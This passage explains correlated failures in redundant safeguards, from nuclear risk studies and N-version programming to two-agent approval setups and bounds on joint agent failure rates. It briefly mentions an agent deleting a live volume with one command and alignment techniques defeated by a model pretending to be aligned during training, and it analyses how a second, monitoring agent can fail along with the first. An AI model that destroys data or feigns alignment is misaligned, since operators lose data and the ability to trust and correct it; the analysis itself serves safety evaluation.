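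Lewis and colleagues also found reasons why the study might be too pessimistic. The main one was that it made little allowance for operators improvising, as they had at Browns Ferry. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, a reply from the electricity industry's research institute, argued that the study's results were probably pessimistic, and at worst optimistic by a factor of less than 4. An agent's operators have less chance to improvise. The operators at Browns Ferry had hours, whereas the PocketOS agent deleted the volume with one command.

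### What later experience showed

In March 1979, six months after the review, part of the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. American reactors had by then run for about 400 reactor-years. At the study's central estimate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of a core melt in that time was 2%, and at the top of its stated range it was about 10%. *Evaluation of the Three Mile Island accident in the context of WASH-1400* judged the accident consistent with the study's probabilities. The accident hardly supports the central estimate, though a single event can't refute it.

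The longer record also points to a higher rate. Apostolakis, a specialist in risk assessment, counts one core damage event in 3,839 American reactor-years. This gives a mean estimate of 2.6 in 10,000 per year, about five times the rate in WASH-1400, though the uncertainty range includes the WASH-1400 rate. Worldwide, the physicist M. V. Ramana, quoted in WISE International's *Nuclear accidents and risk assessments*, counts severe accidents at five power reactors in nearly 15,000 reactor-years. At the WASH-1400 rate of 1 in 20,000 per year, fewer than one would be expected, although the world's reactors include designs that Rasmussen's team did not study. Three of the five reactors were at Fukushima and were hit by the same tsunami.

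Apostolakis rejects such pooling because operators and regulators changed the reactors after each accident. In *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues studied near misses instead. They found large improvements since Three Mile Island and a recent core damage rate close to the figures in current risk assessments.

A near-miss analysis starts from what failed and estimates the chance that the remaining defences would have failed too. The company needs the same kind of conditional rate for C once A and B have happened, and experts can disagree widely about such rates. Lochbaum, a critic of the industry, describes a 1982 NRC study that picked 52 significant events out of 19,400 reports. The Browns Ferry fire ranked second, after Three Mile Island. The industry's analysts put the risk of core damage from the fire at less than 1% of the NRC's figure.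 Both sides knew what had burned, so they disagreed about how likely the surviving equipment and the operators were to fail.

### Common causes in AI agents

Suppose the invented company adds a second agent that must approve every deletion. Several things could make both agents fail on the same command:

- Both run on the same model. Since they have the same weights, the numbers a model learns in training, a request that misleads one is likely to mislead the other.
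- Both work from the same prompt, and the prompt wrongly says that the credentials on the test server can't reach live data.
- Both ask the same tool which server is live, and its list is out of date.
- The first agent tells the second that the server is a test machine, and the second takes this wrong belief as its starting point.

Using different models would remove only the first cause. To address the other three, the company would also need separately written instructions, a second source of information about the servers, and a reviewer that sees the command without the first agent's explanation. These measures would help keep one fault from causing several failures, as cable separation should have done at Browns Ferry.

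Lewis and colleagues doubted that anyone could list every effect of a common cause, and thought the main protection was to deal with the causes themselves, such as fires, floods and human error. An evaluator can apply this approach by introducing one cause at a time into test runs. If the server list is wrong in 1% of real runs, and both agents fail in 30% of test runs with a wrong list, that cause alone makes both agents fail in about 0.3% of real runs. A few hundred test runs are enough to measure the 30%, but the evaluator has to get the 1% from records of real use.

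Agents have no long operating record from which to take a value of β, and a new model or prompt may change that value. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, cite experiments in which agents running on the same model often failed together, and conclude that multiplying their reliabilities is invalid.

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) try to carry over the whole method in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*. Assessors start from aspects of a system, such as its capabilities and what it has access to, and trace paths from these to harm in society. They then estimate likelihood and severity on reference scales and record their reasons. Most of the numbers are structured judgements. Lewis and colleagues accepted expert judgement for individual steps that engineers knew well, but warned of very large errors where nobody had any experience, which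 is the case for many paths from a new AI system to a catastrophe.

The same arithmetic applies to the techniques that developers use to make models safe. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives the example of ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in 10 billion times if they are independent, and 10% of the time if they are perfectly correlated. The beta-factor model covers the cases in between. With β at only 0.1, all ten fail together 1% of the time.

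Dung and Mai then compare seven real techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them, such as a sudden jump in capabilities or a model that pretends to be aligned during training. Learning from human ratings, learning from AI ratings, and training a strong model on a weaker supervisor's labels are all easy to add to current training methods, and all three are vulnerable to the same five conditions. Debate, in which two models argue before a human judge, and representation engineering, which alters a model's internal activity directly, share only one weakness, which is that a model may generalise from its training in dangerous ways. Six of the seven techniques have this weakness.

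These judgements are theoretical, and Dung and Mai call them exploratory. Two techniques that share a weakness may still fail on different occasions, so the comparison doesn't give a value for β, but it suggests which pairs of techniques to test together first.

### Accidents without a failed component

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has a more basic objection. Her book *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) argues that many accidents come from interactions between parts that all work as specified, so a list of component failures would not include them. One of her examples is NASA's Mars Polar Lander, lost in 1999. The most likely explanation is that the landing legs jolted as they unfolded, the sensors registered the jolt, and the software treated the signal as touchdown and shut off the engines while the craft was still in the air. The sensors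 and the software did what their designers had specified. Leveson wants analysts to treat safety as a control problem by asking which commands would be dangerous in which circumstances and what would stop them.

This objection applies to many agent failures. Pan and colleagues describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure. The language model presents the procedure as current, and a technician follows it. The resulting action is wrong, although no single component appears to have failed. An evaluator who measured the error rates of the search tool, the model and the technician separately could miss the problem.

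Risk analysts concede that their lists of possible accidents are incomplete. Rasmussen's team wrote that nobody could prove the team had considered every accident, but thought it unlikely that they had missed one large enough to change the total risk much. Lewis and colleagues agreed that completeness is impossible and asked instead whether the omissions were small. In the three years after WASH-1400 appeared, nobody identified a new accident sequence that doubled the estimated risk, though some of Lewis's group still expected something to turn up. An analyst who discovers a dangerous interaction can also add it to the tree like any other event.

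Three Mile Island gives this reply some support. The accident began with a routine fault. A valve then stuck open and let coolant escape, and the operators cut back the emergency cooling. Six months earlier, Lewis and colleagues had pointed out that WASH-1400 identified routine faults, small leaks and human error as important contributors to the risk, and that the NRC's priorities did not adequately reflect this. The study's list of contributors could have directed attention to the right problems, even if its estimate of the total risk was doubtful.

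Leveson's approach may find hazards that a fault tree omits, but it doesn't produce a rate. An evaluator who needs a rate can check the tree's estimate against runs of the whole system. If the company's tree gives a loss rate of 0.01%, the chance of two or more losses in 2,800 independent runs is about 3%. Two losses would be good evidence that the tree omits a common cause or an interaction, though they wouldn't show which.

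## The Knight–Leveson experiment: separate programs that fail on the same inputs

Identical copies of a component share all their design faults, so engineers sometimes give the same job to components with different designs. In the software version, called N-version programming, several teams write a program to one specification without talking to each other, all the programs run on every input, and a voter picks the majority answer. The proposal dates from 1978, according to *Reliability via N-version programming?* (The Shape of Code, 2026). By the mid-1980s, two separately written programs controlled the slats and flaps of the Airbus A310, and Swedish State Railways used another pair to control signals and points around Gothenburg.

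The case for the method depended on the programs failing independently. If three programs each fail on 1 input in 1,000 and their failures are independent, at least two fail together on only about 3 inputs in a million. Some advocates therefore argued that each program could be less reliable than a single program used alone would have to be, and one suggested buying the programs by mail order from hobbyists.

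### 27 programs and a million inputs

John Knight, at the University of Virginia, and Nancy Leveson, then at the University of California, Irvine, tested the assumption directly. Their 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, reported on 27 programs, each written by a different student, nine at Virginia and 18 at Irvine. Each program read simulated radar reflections, checked 15 mostly geometric conditions and decided whether to launch a missile at the detected object.

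A program had to pass 200 random test cases to enter the experiment. Each program got a different set, because a common set might have filtered out faults the programs shared. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs. For each input, a program produced 241 yes-or-no results. It failed if it crashed or if any result differed from the reference program's, which had already gone through several million tests.

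Twenty-three of the 27 programs failed on fewer than 1 input in 1,000, and six of those never failed. The worst failed on 9,656 inputs, just under 1%, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. If the programs had failed independently at these rates, two or more would have failed together on about 127 of the million inputs, but they did so on 1,255.

| Programs failing on the same input | Inputs observed | Inputs expected under independence |
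|---|---|---|
| 2 | 551 | 126 |
| 3 | 343 | 0.45 |
| 4 or more | 361 | 0.001 |

Eight programs failed at once on two of the inputs. Multiplying the programs' individual failure rates, as if they failed independently, gives a probability that is wrong by a factor of about 4 for exactly two programs failing on the same input, by a factor of several hundred for three, and by far more for four.

Knight and Leveson formally tested independence by counting the inputs on which two or more programs failed. Under independence, this count has a standard deviation of about 11. The observed count was 100 standard deviations above the expected count, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

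Dependence varied widely from pair to pair. Program 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and program 20, from Irvine, failed on all of them. Their joint failure rate was at the upper Fréchet bound, whereas independence would have given 0.3 shared failures. Programs 6 and 22 shared 15 failures, close to the 11 expected under independence, and many pairs shared none. Although all these programs came out of the same process, the average dependence would have been a poor guide to any particular pair.

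Contact between the students doesn't explain the result, since every shared fault that Knight and Leveson found in their first analysis involved programs from both universities. Inexperience wasn't the whole problem either, because the programmer with the most experience in real-time systems made several faults that others also made.

Several students made the same geometry mistake. To check whether three points lie on a straight line, they computed the angle at one of them and tested whether it was zero, forgetting that 180 degrees also means a straight line. This made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed whenever the second did. Another shared fault rarely made programs fail together. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which goes wrong in borderline cases when precision is limited. This made each of their programs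 fail between 71 and 206 times, but it made more than one of them fail on the same input only eight times.

### The dispute over the result

Nearly all the criticism came from Algirdas Avizienis, a proponent of N-version programming at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and three former students. Knight and Leveson answered them point by point in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, about five years after first presenting the experiment.

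The critics' main evidence was a UCLA experiment with six programs. The team removed 82 faults before accepting the programs, and only one pair of these was identical. Knight and Leveson replied that a voter compares outputs, so the relevant measure is how often programs fail on the same input. They found no sign that the UCLA team had tested whether such failures were independent. In Knight and Leveson's own experiment, many of the coinciding failures came from faults that looked unrelated, sometimes in different parts of the program. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) examines these faults in detail.

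Avizienis also blamed a "casual programming process". But Knight and Leveson's programs had an average failure rate of 0.07%, much lower than the 27% in an earlier UCLA experiment, although Knight and Leveson acknowledged that the UCLA test inputs may have been unusually hard. They added that the 64-page specification for the six UCLA programs prescribed the algorithms, which left programmers less room to differ than Knight and Leveson's short specification did.

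Mark Joseph, one of the former students, made a stronger objection, that a voter outputs a wrong answer only if a majority of programs are wrong in the same way. If they are wrong in different ways, the voter finds no majority. Knight and Leveson counted that as a failure too, because the system has stopped doing its job. Who is right depends on whether the system can stop safely. A missile defence system can't, so producing no answer is a failure. When the two Swedish programs disagreed, the signals turned red, so only identical errors were dangerous.

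A NASA-led project, in which programmers at four universities wrote 20 programs, independently confirmed the result. Knight and Leveson report that the project's team, which included one of their critics, John Kelly, collected the same kind of data and reached the same conclusion. NASA describes the project in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*.

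Majority voting still reduced failures on average. Across all the groups of three that can be formed from the 27 programs, the average failure rate of a majority vote was 0.004%, about 17 times lower than that of a single program. If the programs had failed independently, the rate would have been about 0.0001%. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) point out in *Modelling software design diversity* that some trios were less reliable than some single programs. Knight and Leveson claimed only that independence had failed for this one problem, with programs of a few hundred lines, and that nobody should rely on independence for critical systems without further evidence.

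### Inputs that are hard for everyone

Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee, at NASA's Langley Research Center, had already explained in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985) how programs can fail together even if their programmers never influence each other. Their model treats writing a program as a random draw from all the programs that programmers might write. The share of those programs that fail on input x, written θ(x), measures how difficult x is.

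Draw two programs independently. On a particular input x, each fails with probability θ(x), and knowing that one has failed says nothing about the other, so both fail with probability θ(x)². In use, the input is random too. Averaging over inputs gives

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ),

where E is the average over inputs and Var is the variance. The second equality is just the definition of variance. The average failure rate of one program is E[θ], so the first term is the independence product and the second is the error in it. A variance is never negative, and it is zero only if all inputs are equally difficult.

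Suppose programs fail 1% of the time on average, but all the failures come from a tenth of the inputs, on which 10% of programs fail. Then E[θ²] = 0.1 × 0.1² = 0.1%, ten times the product of 0.01%. The reason is that a failure is evidence about the input. Once one program has failed, the input must belong to the difficult tenth, where the other program fails 10% of the time instead of 1%. With m programs, the chance that all of them fail is E[θᵐ], and the gap widens:

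| Source of the 1% average failure rate | Two programs both fail | Three programs all fail |
|---|---|---|
| All inputs, each failing 1% of programs | 0.01% | 0.0001% |
| 10% of inputs, each failing 10% of programs | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 2% of inputs, each failing 50% of programs | 0.5% | 0.25% |
| 1% of inputs, each failing every program | 1% | 1% |

Measuring one program at a time gives the same 1% in every row. Eckhardt and Lee calculate how differences in difficulty between inputs affect majority voting, using a hypothetical spread of difficulty and programs that fail 0.02% of the time on average. If the programs failed independently, five would be enough for the majority to be wrong less than once in a billion inputs. With that spread of difficulty, it takes 17. On an input that more than half of programmers would get wrong, adding programs makes a wrong majority more likely.

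The formula describes the average over all pairs of programs that programmers might have written. It can't determine how often two particular programs fail together, since they may share every failure, like programs 8 and 20, or none. Littlewood and colleagues also doubt that anyone could estimate θ(x) for a new piece of software, because that would take many separately written versions.

Agents are easier to study in this respect, because an evaluator can run the same agent on the same task as often as the budget allows. Running the agent twice on each task in a large random sample is enough to estimate E[θ²], the share of tasks on which both runs fail. If that share is well above the square of the overall failure rate, difficulty varies between tasks.

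### Different methods, different difficulties

Eckhardt and Lee's model draws both programs from the same population. In 1989, Littlewood and Miller's *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* extended it to programs developed by deliberately different methods, for example in different programming languages. Methods A and B now have their own difficulty functions, θA and θB, and the same averaging gives

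P(both fail) = E[θA] × E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB).

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. If the inputs that are hard for method A are easy for method B, and vice versa, the two programs fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation in data from the Knight–Leveson experiment and a negative one in a rather contrived experiment with deliberately planted errors. Littlewood and colleagues see no way to justify assuming a negative correlation for a real system.

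A weaker guarantee holds without that assumption. Since (θA − θB)² is never negative, E[θAθB] can't exceed the average of E[θA²] and E[θB²]. A mixed pair is therefore at least as good as the average of an all-A pair and an all-B pair. It can still be worse than the better of those two pairs if one method produces much less reliable programs.

The invented company's errors also have different difficulty functions. A wrong guess about the system, a stray credential and a removed backup are each more likely on some tasks than on others. If the three errors are independent on any given task, the loss rate is E[θAθBθC]. Suppose they happen only on the same fifth of the tasks, with rates there of 25%, 50% and 10%. The marginal rates are still 5%, 10% and 2%, but the loss rate is 0.2 × 0.25 × 0.50 × 0.10 = 0.25%, which is 25 times the 0.01% we would get by multiplying the marginal rates.

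Differences between tasks could also make the loss rate lower than the product of the separate rates. Suppose half the servers are old, with clear labels and many stray credentials, so that A occurs in 1% of runs there and B in 18%. On the new servers, A occurs in 9% of runs and B in 2%. If C is equally common everywhere, the loss rate is 0.0036%, about a third of the product.

An evaluator who knows which tasks are difficult can measure each error separately on those tasks, which takes far fewer runs than observing a loss. But calculating the loss rate from these measurements leaves out any influence that one error has on another within a run.

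### What testing and independence cannot establish

In two 1993 papers, researchers argued that nobody could show before deployment that complex software met aviation's target of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculate how long it would take to observe a rare failure through testing. A system that fails with probability one in a billion during a ten-hour flight runs for about 10 billion hours on average before it fails. Testing one copy would therefore take more than a million years on average to produce a failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years. Extrapolating from the debugging record helps little. They fitted a trend to six programs from an earlier experiment and estimated that finding the last fault that had to be removed would take at least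 45,000 years of testing for each program.

Testers might get round this by assuming that programs fail independently. Three programs that each fail once in a million executions, a rate that testers can measure, would then have a wrong majority about 3 times in a trillion executions, or about once in 100 million hours at one execution per second. Without the assumption, the same measurements are consistent with anything from no wrong majorities to about one every 100 hours.

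The independence assumption can't be tested at these rates. Butler and Finelli imagine programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, two programs would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If the true rate were once in 10 million hours, a 100-year test would still have about a 92% chance of showing no joint failure, and the testers might well conclude that the programs were independent. A more elaborate model of dependence has the same problem, because testers would have to check it where joint failures are too rare to observe. Experiments like Knight and Leveson's can refute independence when joint failures are common, but they can't confirm it when joint failures are extremely rare.

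In the other paper, *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini considered testing, debugging trends, redundancy and good engineering practice. They concluded that even combined, these often fell several orders of magnitude short of what some real applications demanded.

The two papers rule out something fairly narrow. Before a system is in use, nobody can show by experiment that its failure rate is below the range that feasible testing can reach. Failure-free tests of the whole system can't show it, and multiplying component failure rates relies on an assumption of independence that those tests can't check. The system may still be that reliable, and redundancy may have helped make it so.

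Testing can verify higher limits on the failure rate. The protection software of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England passed a test large enough to show, with 99% confidence, that it fails on no more than 1 demand in 10,000. Such a test requires about 46,000 demands without a failure. The invented company needs 30,000 runs without a failure to show the same limit with 95% confidence, which is also expensive but possible. At 95% confidence, a limit of one in a billion would take 3 billion runs.

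The boundary also moves. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini look back at their earlier paper and deny that they ever set a fixed numerical limit, though others had credited them with one. Faster computers had made much longer tests feasible, and doubts about whether the test environment and the checking of answers were correct had become more important. If an automatic grader overlooks one kind of data loss, running 3 billion tests instead of 30,000 will not reveal it.

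The one possibility Butler and Finelli left open was to express the joint rate in terms of quantities that moderate testing can measure. Reichherzer and colleagues attempt something like this for language models with altered-model sampling.

### Language models that give the same wrong answer

Writing several versions of a program used to multiply the cost. Language models have made extra versions cheap, and The Shape of Code reports that people have begun to experiment with generating many from one specification. A company can also easily ask models from several developers the same question, or have one model check another. How much that helps depends on whether the models make different mistakes.

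Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on Helm, a public leaderboard run by Stanford, and of 349 models to 12,032 questions on a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face. For each pair of models, they measured how often both chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On Helm this happened 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if models picked among the wrong answers at random. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

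Two models can agree on wrong answers more often than random picking would predict because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. The shared cause would then be in the questions, like the forgotten 180 degrees. Some entries in the answer key may also be wrong, and two models that both answered those questions correctly would appear to share an error.

With other features held constant, pairs from the same company agreed more, by about 7 percentage points on Hugging Face but only 2 on Helm. A shared base architecture added about 8 points on Hugging Face, and models of similar size also agreed more. The more accurate two models were, the more often their remaining errors matched, even if they came from different companies and had different architectures. Buying the two best models from competing developers may therefore add less protection than it seems to.

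Kim and colleagues found that when one model grades another, it marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same answer itself, so it overrates models that are less accurate than it is. They also simulated a job market in which 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model to rank the same applicants, then interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%. Not all of the difference comes from errors, because the firms were filling the same job and some applicants were a poor match for it.

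The 60% figure is the chance that two models give the same answer when both are wrong, and it doesn't measure how often both are wrong. At that rate, two models that each miss 20% of questions would give the same wrong answer on 2.4% of all questions if they miss questions independently, and on 12% if they always miss the same ones.

When a second agent approves or blocks deletions, the company needs to know how often that agent approves a deletion the first agent should never have proposed. The company can find this out only by giving both agents the same tasks. Measuring how often the agents agree on the wrong answer doesn't help, because there are only two possible answers, so two agents that are both wrong always agree.

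## Eighteen thousand two-agent missions: bounds that do not assume independence

In August 2026, Bhardwaj and colleagues published an experiment that gave pairs of agents the same tasks, called missions, and counted how often both agents failed. The missions were small retail and finance jobs, such as applying a refund policy or checking a payment against a watchlist. The first agent worked on the mission and handed its output to the second. Each agent had rules to obey, and fixed code, rather than another language model, checked whether it had broken any. The team committed its hypotheses, sample sizes and analysis method to a code repository before generating any results.

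The first agent always ran Mistral Small 24B. The second agent ran the same model in 6,000 missions, Mistral's smaller Ministral 8B in another 6,000, and Google's Gemma 3 12B in the remaining 6,000.

### How often both agents failed

| Second agent's model | First agent fails | Second agent fails | Both fail | Both would fail if independent | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 39.4% | 37.2% | 36.3% | 14.6% | 784 |
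| Another model, same vendor | 39.3% | 50.8% | 38.2% | 19.9% | 131 |
| Another model, another vendor | 37.9% | 36.9% | 33.1% | 14.0% | 107 |

When both agents ran the same model, at least one of them failed in 2,418 missions, and both failed in 2,177 (90.0%) of those. The second agent failed in 92% of the missions in which the first failed, but in only 1.4% of the others. Both agents failed in 36.3% of all same-model missions, which is close to the upper Fréchet bound of 37.2%, the highest joint rate possible given how often each agent failed.

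The odds ratio compares the second agent's odds of failing in two situations. When the first agent had failed, the odds were 2,177 to 189, or about 11.5 to 1. When it had succeeded, they were 52 to 3,582, or about 1 to 69. Dividing one by the other gives about 790, and independence would give 1. (The 784 in the table includes a standard correction for small counts.)

Giving the second agent a different model cut the odds ratio by a factor of six or seven but barely changed the joint failure rate, which is what matters to a company choosing a second agent. With the Google model, the joint rate fell from 36.3% to 33.1%, partly because the missions drawn were easier, since the unchanged first agent also failed less often. With the smaller Mistral model, the joint rate rose to 38.2% because that model fails more often.

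Bhardwaj and colleagues had predicted that a different vendor would reduce the dependence further, but they found no reliable drop. The odds ratio for the other Mistral model was 1.2 times that for the Google model (95% confidence interval 0.9 to 1.7). One model of each kind is too few to settle whether vendors matter, and other studies disagree with each other. Kim and colleagues concluded that errors are substantially more correlated between models from the same developer. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found little difference when leading models judged which of two answers was better. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.42 when the judges came from different providers and 0.40 when both were versions of Google's Gemini.

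The handoff could cause part of the dependence, because a bad output from the first agent makes the second agent's job harder, so the team also tested agents that worked on the same mission without seeing each other's output. Their failures were still strongly dependent, with odds ratios of about 160 to 205 for one pair running the same model. That is well below 784, so passing on mistakes may explain some of the difference, though the arrangements also differed in other ways. This pair also served as a control, keeping its model while the team changed the model of a third agent. The pair's dependence did not change significantly in any of 15 comparisons.

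Replacing one model with another changes both where the agent fails and how often, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest comparing two different models that fail equally often, but they have not done this.

### From common failures to rare ones

These agents failed in roughly 40% of missions, whereas each error in a disaster may occur in 1% of runs or fewer. High failure rates limit how far the joint failure rate can exceed the product of the two agents' failure rates, which is the joint rate if failures are independent. The two agents can't fail together more often than the more reliable one fails, so the ratio of the joint rate to the product can't exceed 1 divided by the larger failure rate. For the same-model pair that limit is 2.54, and the measured ratio was 2.48. For two agents that each fail 1% of the time, the limit is 100.

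It is therefore unclear which number from the experiment to apply to rare failures. Suppose two agents each fail 1% of the time, so that independence would give a joint rate of 0.01%. The answer depends on which property of the same-model pair they share:

| Property carried over from the same-model pair | Resulting joint rate |
|---|---|
| The joint rate is 2.48 times the independence product | 0.025% |
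| The odds ratio is 784 | 0.70% |
| Both fail in 90% of the missions in which either fails | 0.95% |

The last figure is 38 times the first, and nothing in the 18,000 missions favours one over another.

A smaller test by Bhardwaj and colleagues provides some evidence about rarer failures. The first agent ran Grok 4.5, a much stronger model, and the second ran Mistral Small. The first agent failed in 33 of 1,901 missions (1.7%) and the second in 113 (5.9%), including all 33 in which the first failed. The two agents therefore failed together 17 times as often as they would have if their failures were independent, and as often as the marginal rates allow. But this was again a handoff, so the second agent may have inherited the first agent's mistakes.

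Hossain and colleagues compared three judges that don't pass work to each other, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, on 400 pairs of answers. Each judge was wrong 7–9% of the time, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independence would predict. The maximum possible at these error rates is about 12 times. The team tried to adjust for the difficulty of each pair, using weaker models' errors as a guide, but the correlation between the three judges' errors hardly changed.

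The ratio was larger in both of these cases than in the main experiment, so 2.5 would be a poor guide to rare failures. But rare failures do not always coincide as often as possible. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, where most programs rarely failed, many pairs shared no failures. None of these experiments measured agents that fail as rarely as 1 time in 1,000.

### Measures that can reverse an ordering

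Researchers often summarise dependence in a single number. The Jaccard index is the share of missions with at least one failure in which both agents fail, which is the 90.0% reported above. The phi coefficient is the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no variables. With p_A and p_B as the marginal failure rates,

phi = (P(both fail) − p_A × p_B) / √(p_A(1 − p_A) × p_B(1 − p_B)).

By both measures, failures seem to coincide more for models from different vendors than for two models from the same vendor. The odds ratio points the other way, though not significantly:

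| Second agent's model | Jaccard index | Highest possible Jaccard index | Phi | Highest possible phi | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another model, same vendor | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 131 |
| Another model, another vendor | 0.79 | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.98 | 107 |

The reversal occurs because the agents' individual failure rates limit how high both measures can go, but don't limit the odds ratio. The smaller Mistral model fails in 51% of missions and its partner in 39%, so it must fail alone in at least 11% of missions, however closely the failures are linked. Those lone failures lower both measures. This pair reaches about 95% of the highest Jaccard index its failure rates allow, whereas the pair from different vendors reaches about 82%. In the Grok test, the Jaccard index was only 0.29 even though every failure of the first agent coincided with one of the second.

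Bhardwaj and colleagues disclose that they decided to emphasise the odds ratio only after seeing the reversal. Their preregistered measure, Kendall's tau, also shows more dependence between agents using the same model than between agents using models from different vendors. The Jaccard index is also valid, and it is useful in practice because it measures how often a second agent fails along with the first. An evaluator can avoid choosing between these measures by publishing four counts: how often both agents failed, only the first, only the second, and neither. Readers can calculate all of the measures, and the joint rate, from those counts.

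With more than two agents, the average correlation across pairs can also be misleading. Hossain and colleagues found that when shared errors are concentrated in a few judges, this average can fall while majority decisions become less reliable.

### The worst case that measured pairs allow

An evaluator who knows how often each pair of errors occurs together can bound how often all the errors occur together, without assuming anything else about how they depend on each other. The bounds come from a linear program, which finds the largest or smallest value of a quantity under constraints that are all simple sums.

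With m errors, a run can show any of 2ᵐ patterns. For the invented company's three errors there are eight: none of them, A alone, B alone, C alone, A and B only, A and C only, B and C only, or all three. The unknowns are the shares of runs with each pattern. They can't be negative, they add up to 100%, and they have to match every rate the evaluator has measured. For example,

(A alone) + (A and B only) + (A and C only) + (all three) = P(A) = 5%

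(B and C only) + (all three) = P(B and C).

The program finds the set of shares that meets these constraints and puts the most runs in "all three". The true shares also meet the constraints, so the true joint rate can't be higher than the "all three" share in that set.

Suppose the company measures A and B together in 1.0% of runs, A and C in 0.6%, and B and C in 0.4%. Every run with all three errors is also a run with B and C, so at most 0.4% of runs can have all three. The following shares show that the rate could really be that high:

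| Errors in the run | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| All three | 0.4% |
| A and B only | 0.6% |
| A and C only | 0.2% |
| B and C only | 0% |
| A alone | 3.8% |
| B alone | 9.0% |
| C alone | 1.4% |
| None | 84.6% |

The upper bound has fallen from 2% to 0.4%, or from 20,000 losses a day to 4,000. It is still 40 times the independence product, and the lower bound is still 0. With three rare errors, the upper bound is the smallest pair rate, so finding it doesn't require software. The program is more useful with four or more errors, where several constraints can combine to give a tighter bound. The number of patterns doubles with each added error, from 16 with four errors to about a million with 20.

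Measured rates are uncertain, so Bhardwaj and colleagues replace each one with a confidence interval. They divide a 5% chance of error among the intervals, so that with 95% confidence every true rate lies within its interval. Each rate in the program can then take any value in its interval. If the company's pair rates came from 10,000 runs, B and C would have occurred together in 40 of them. The upper limit on that pair rate, and so on the loss rate, would be about 0.6%.

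This method often takes a lot of testing to produce a weak bound. By the rule of three, 750 runs of the whole system without a loss would put the loss rate below 0.4% with 95% confidence. If the company records all three errors in the same runs, it should count the losses directly. Pair rates are useful when nobody can test everything together. For example, one team may test A and B on a server whose backups can't be removed, while another has records of B and C. All the rates must describe the same mix of tasks and the same version of the agent, or the bound may not hold.

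### Joint success and joint failure

Bhardwaj and colleagues use the program to bound joint success from below, because they want to certify a chain of agents that works only if every agent does. To bound the rate of a conjunctive failure, an evaluator replaces each success with an error and looks for the highest joint rate instead of the lowest. This change is needed because a guarantee that all the agents succeed in 41% of missions does not rule out that they all fail in the other 59%.

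They tested the method on 717 missions with four agents running the same model. All four succeeded in 53.3% of the missions. The team pretended not to know this and calculated what the other rates implied:

| Rates supplied to the program | Range for joint success if the rates are exact | Guaranteed joint success with confidence intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Single agents and pairs | 50.8% to 55.7% | 24.55% |
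| Single agents, pairs and triples | 52.7% to 53.4% | 41.16% |

Adding the four triple rates raised the guaranteed floor by 16.6 percentage points. In both rows, most of the gap between the floor and the true 53.3% comes from sampling error, because the program can set every rate to the worst value in its interval at once. A direct count of the same 717 missions would give a guaranteed floor of about 50%.

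### Fitted models that grow confident in a wrong answer

An evaluator who wants a single estimate rather than a worst case could fit a model of the dependence, commonly a Gaussian copula. This model gives each agent a hidden score drawn from a bell curve, and the agent fails if its score falls below a threshold. In the simplest version, one shared factor links the scores. The evaluator sets the thresholds to match the marginal rates and the strength of the shared factor to match the pair rates. The model then gives a rate for every combination of failures.

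The weakness is that data on single agents and pairs don't determine how often three or more agents fail together. Bhardwaj and colleagues construct an example in which three agents each fail 40% of the time and any two fail together 26.5% of the time. Under a Gaussian copula with these rates, all three fail together 20.4% of the time. But the same rates also fit a case where the third agent fails whenever the other two do, so all three fail together 26.5% of the time.

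More data makes the problem worse. Suppose the fitted model's estimate is too optimistic by a fixed amount. A confidence bound includes a margin for sampling error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the number of runs n grows. Once the margin is smaller than the model's error, the whole interval lies on the optimistic side of the true value. The chance that the bound is correct then goes to zero, by the theorem.

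Bhardwaj and colleagues checked this by simulation, using lower bounds on joint success that should be correct 95% of the time. In the example, true joint success is 33.0% and the copula's answer is 39.2%. They repeated each test 200 times:

| Simulated missions | Bound correct when the copula is wrong | Bound correct when the copula is right |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 36% | 95% |
| 500 | 7% | 96% |
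| 1,000 | 3% | 96% |
| 2,000 | 1% | 94% |

The linear program's bound was correct every time. It was also much more cautious than it needed to be when the copula was right.

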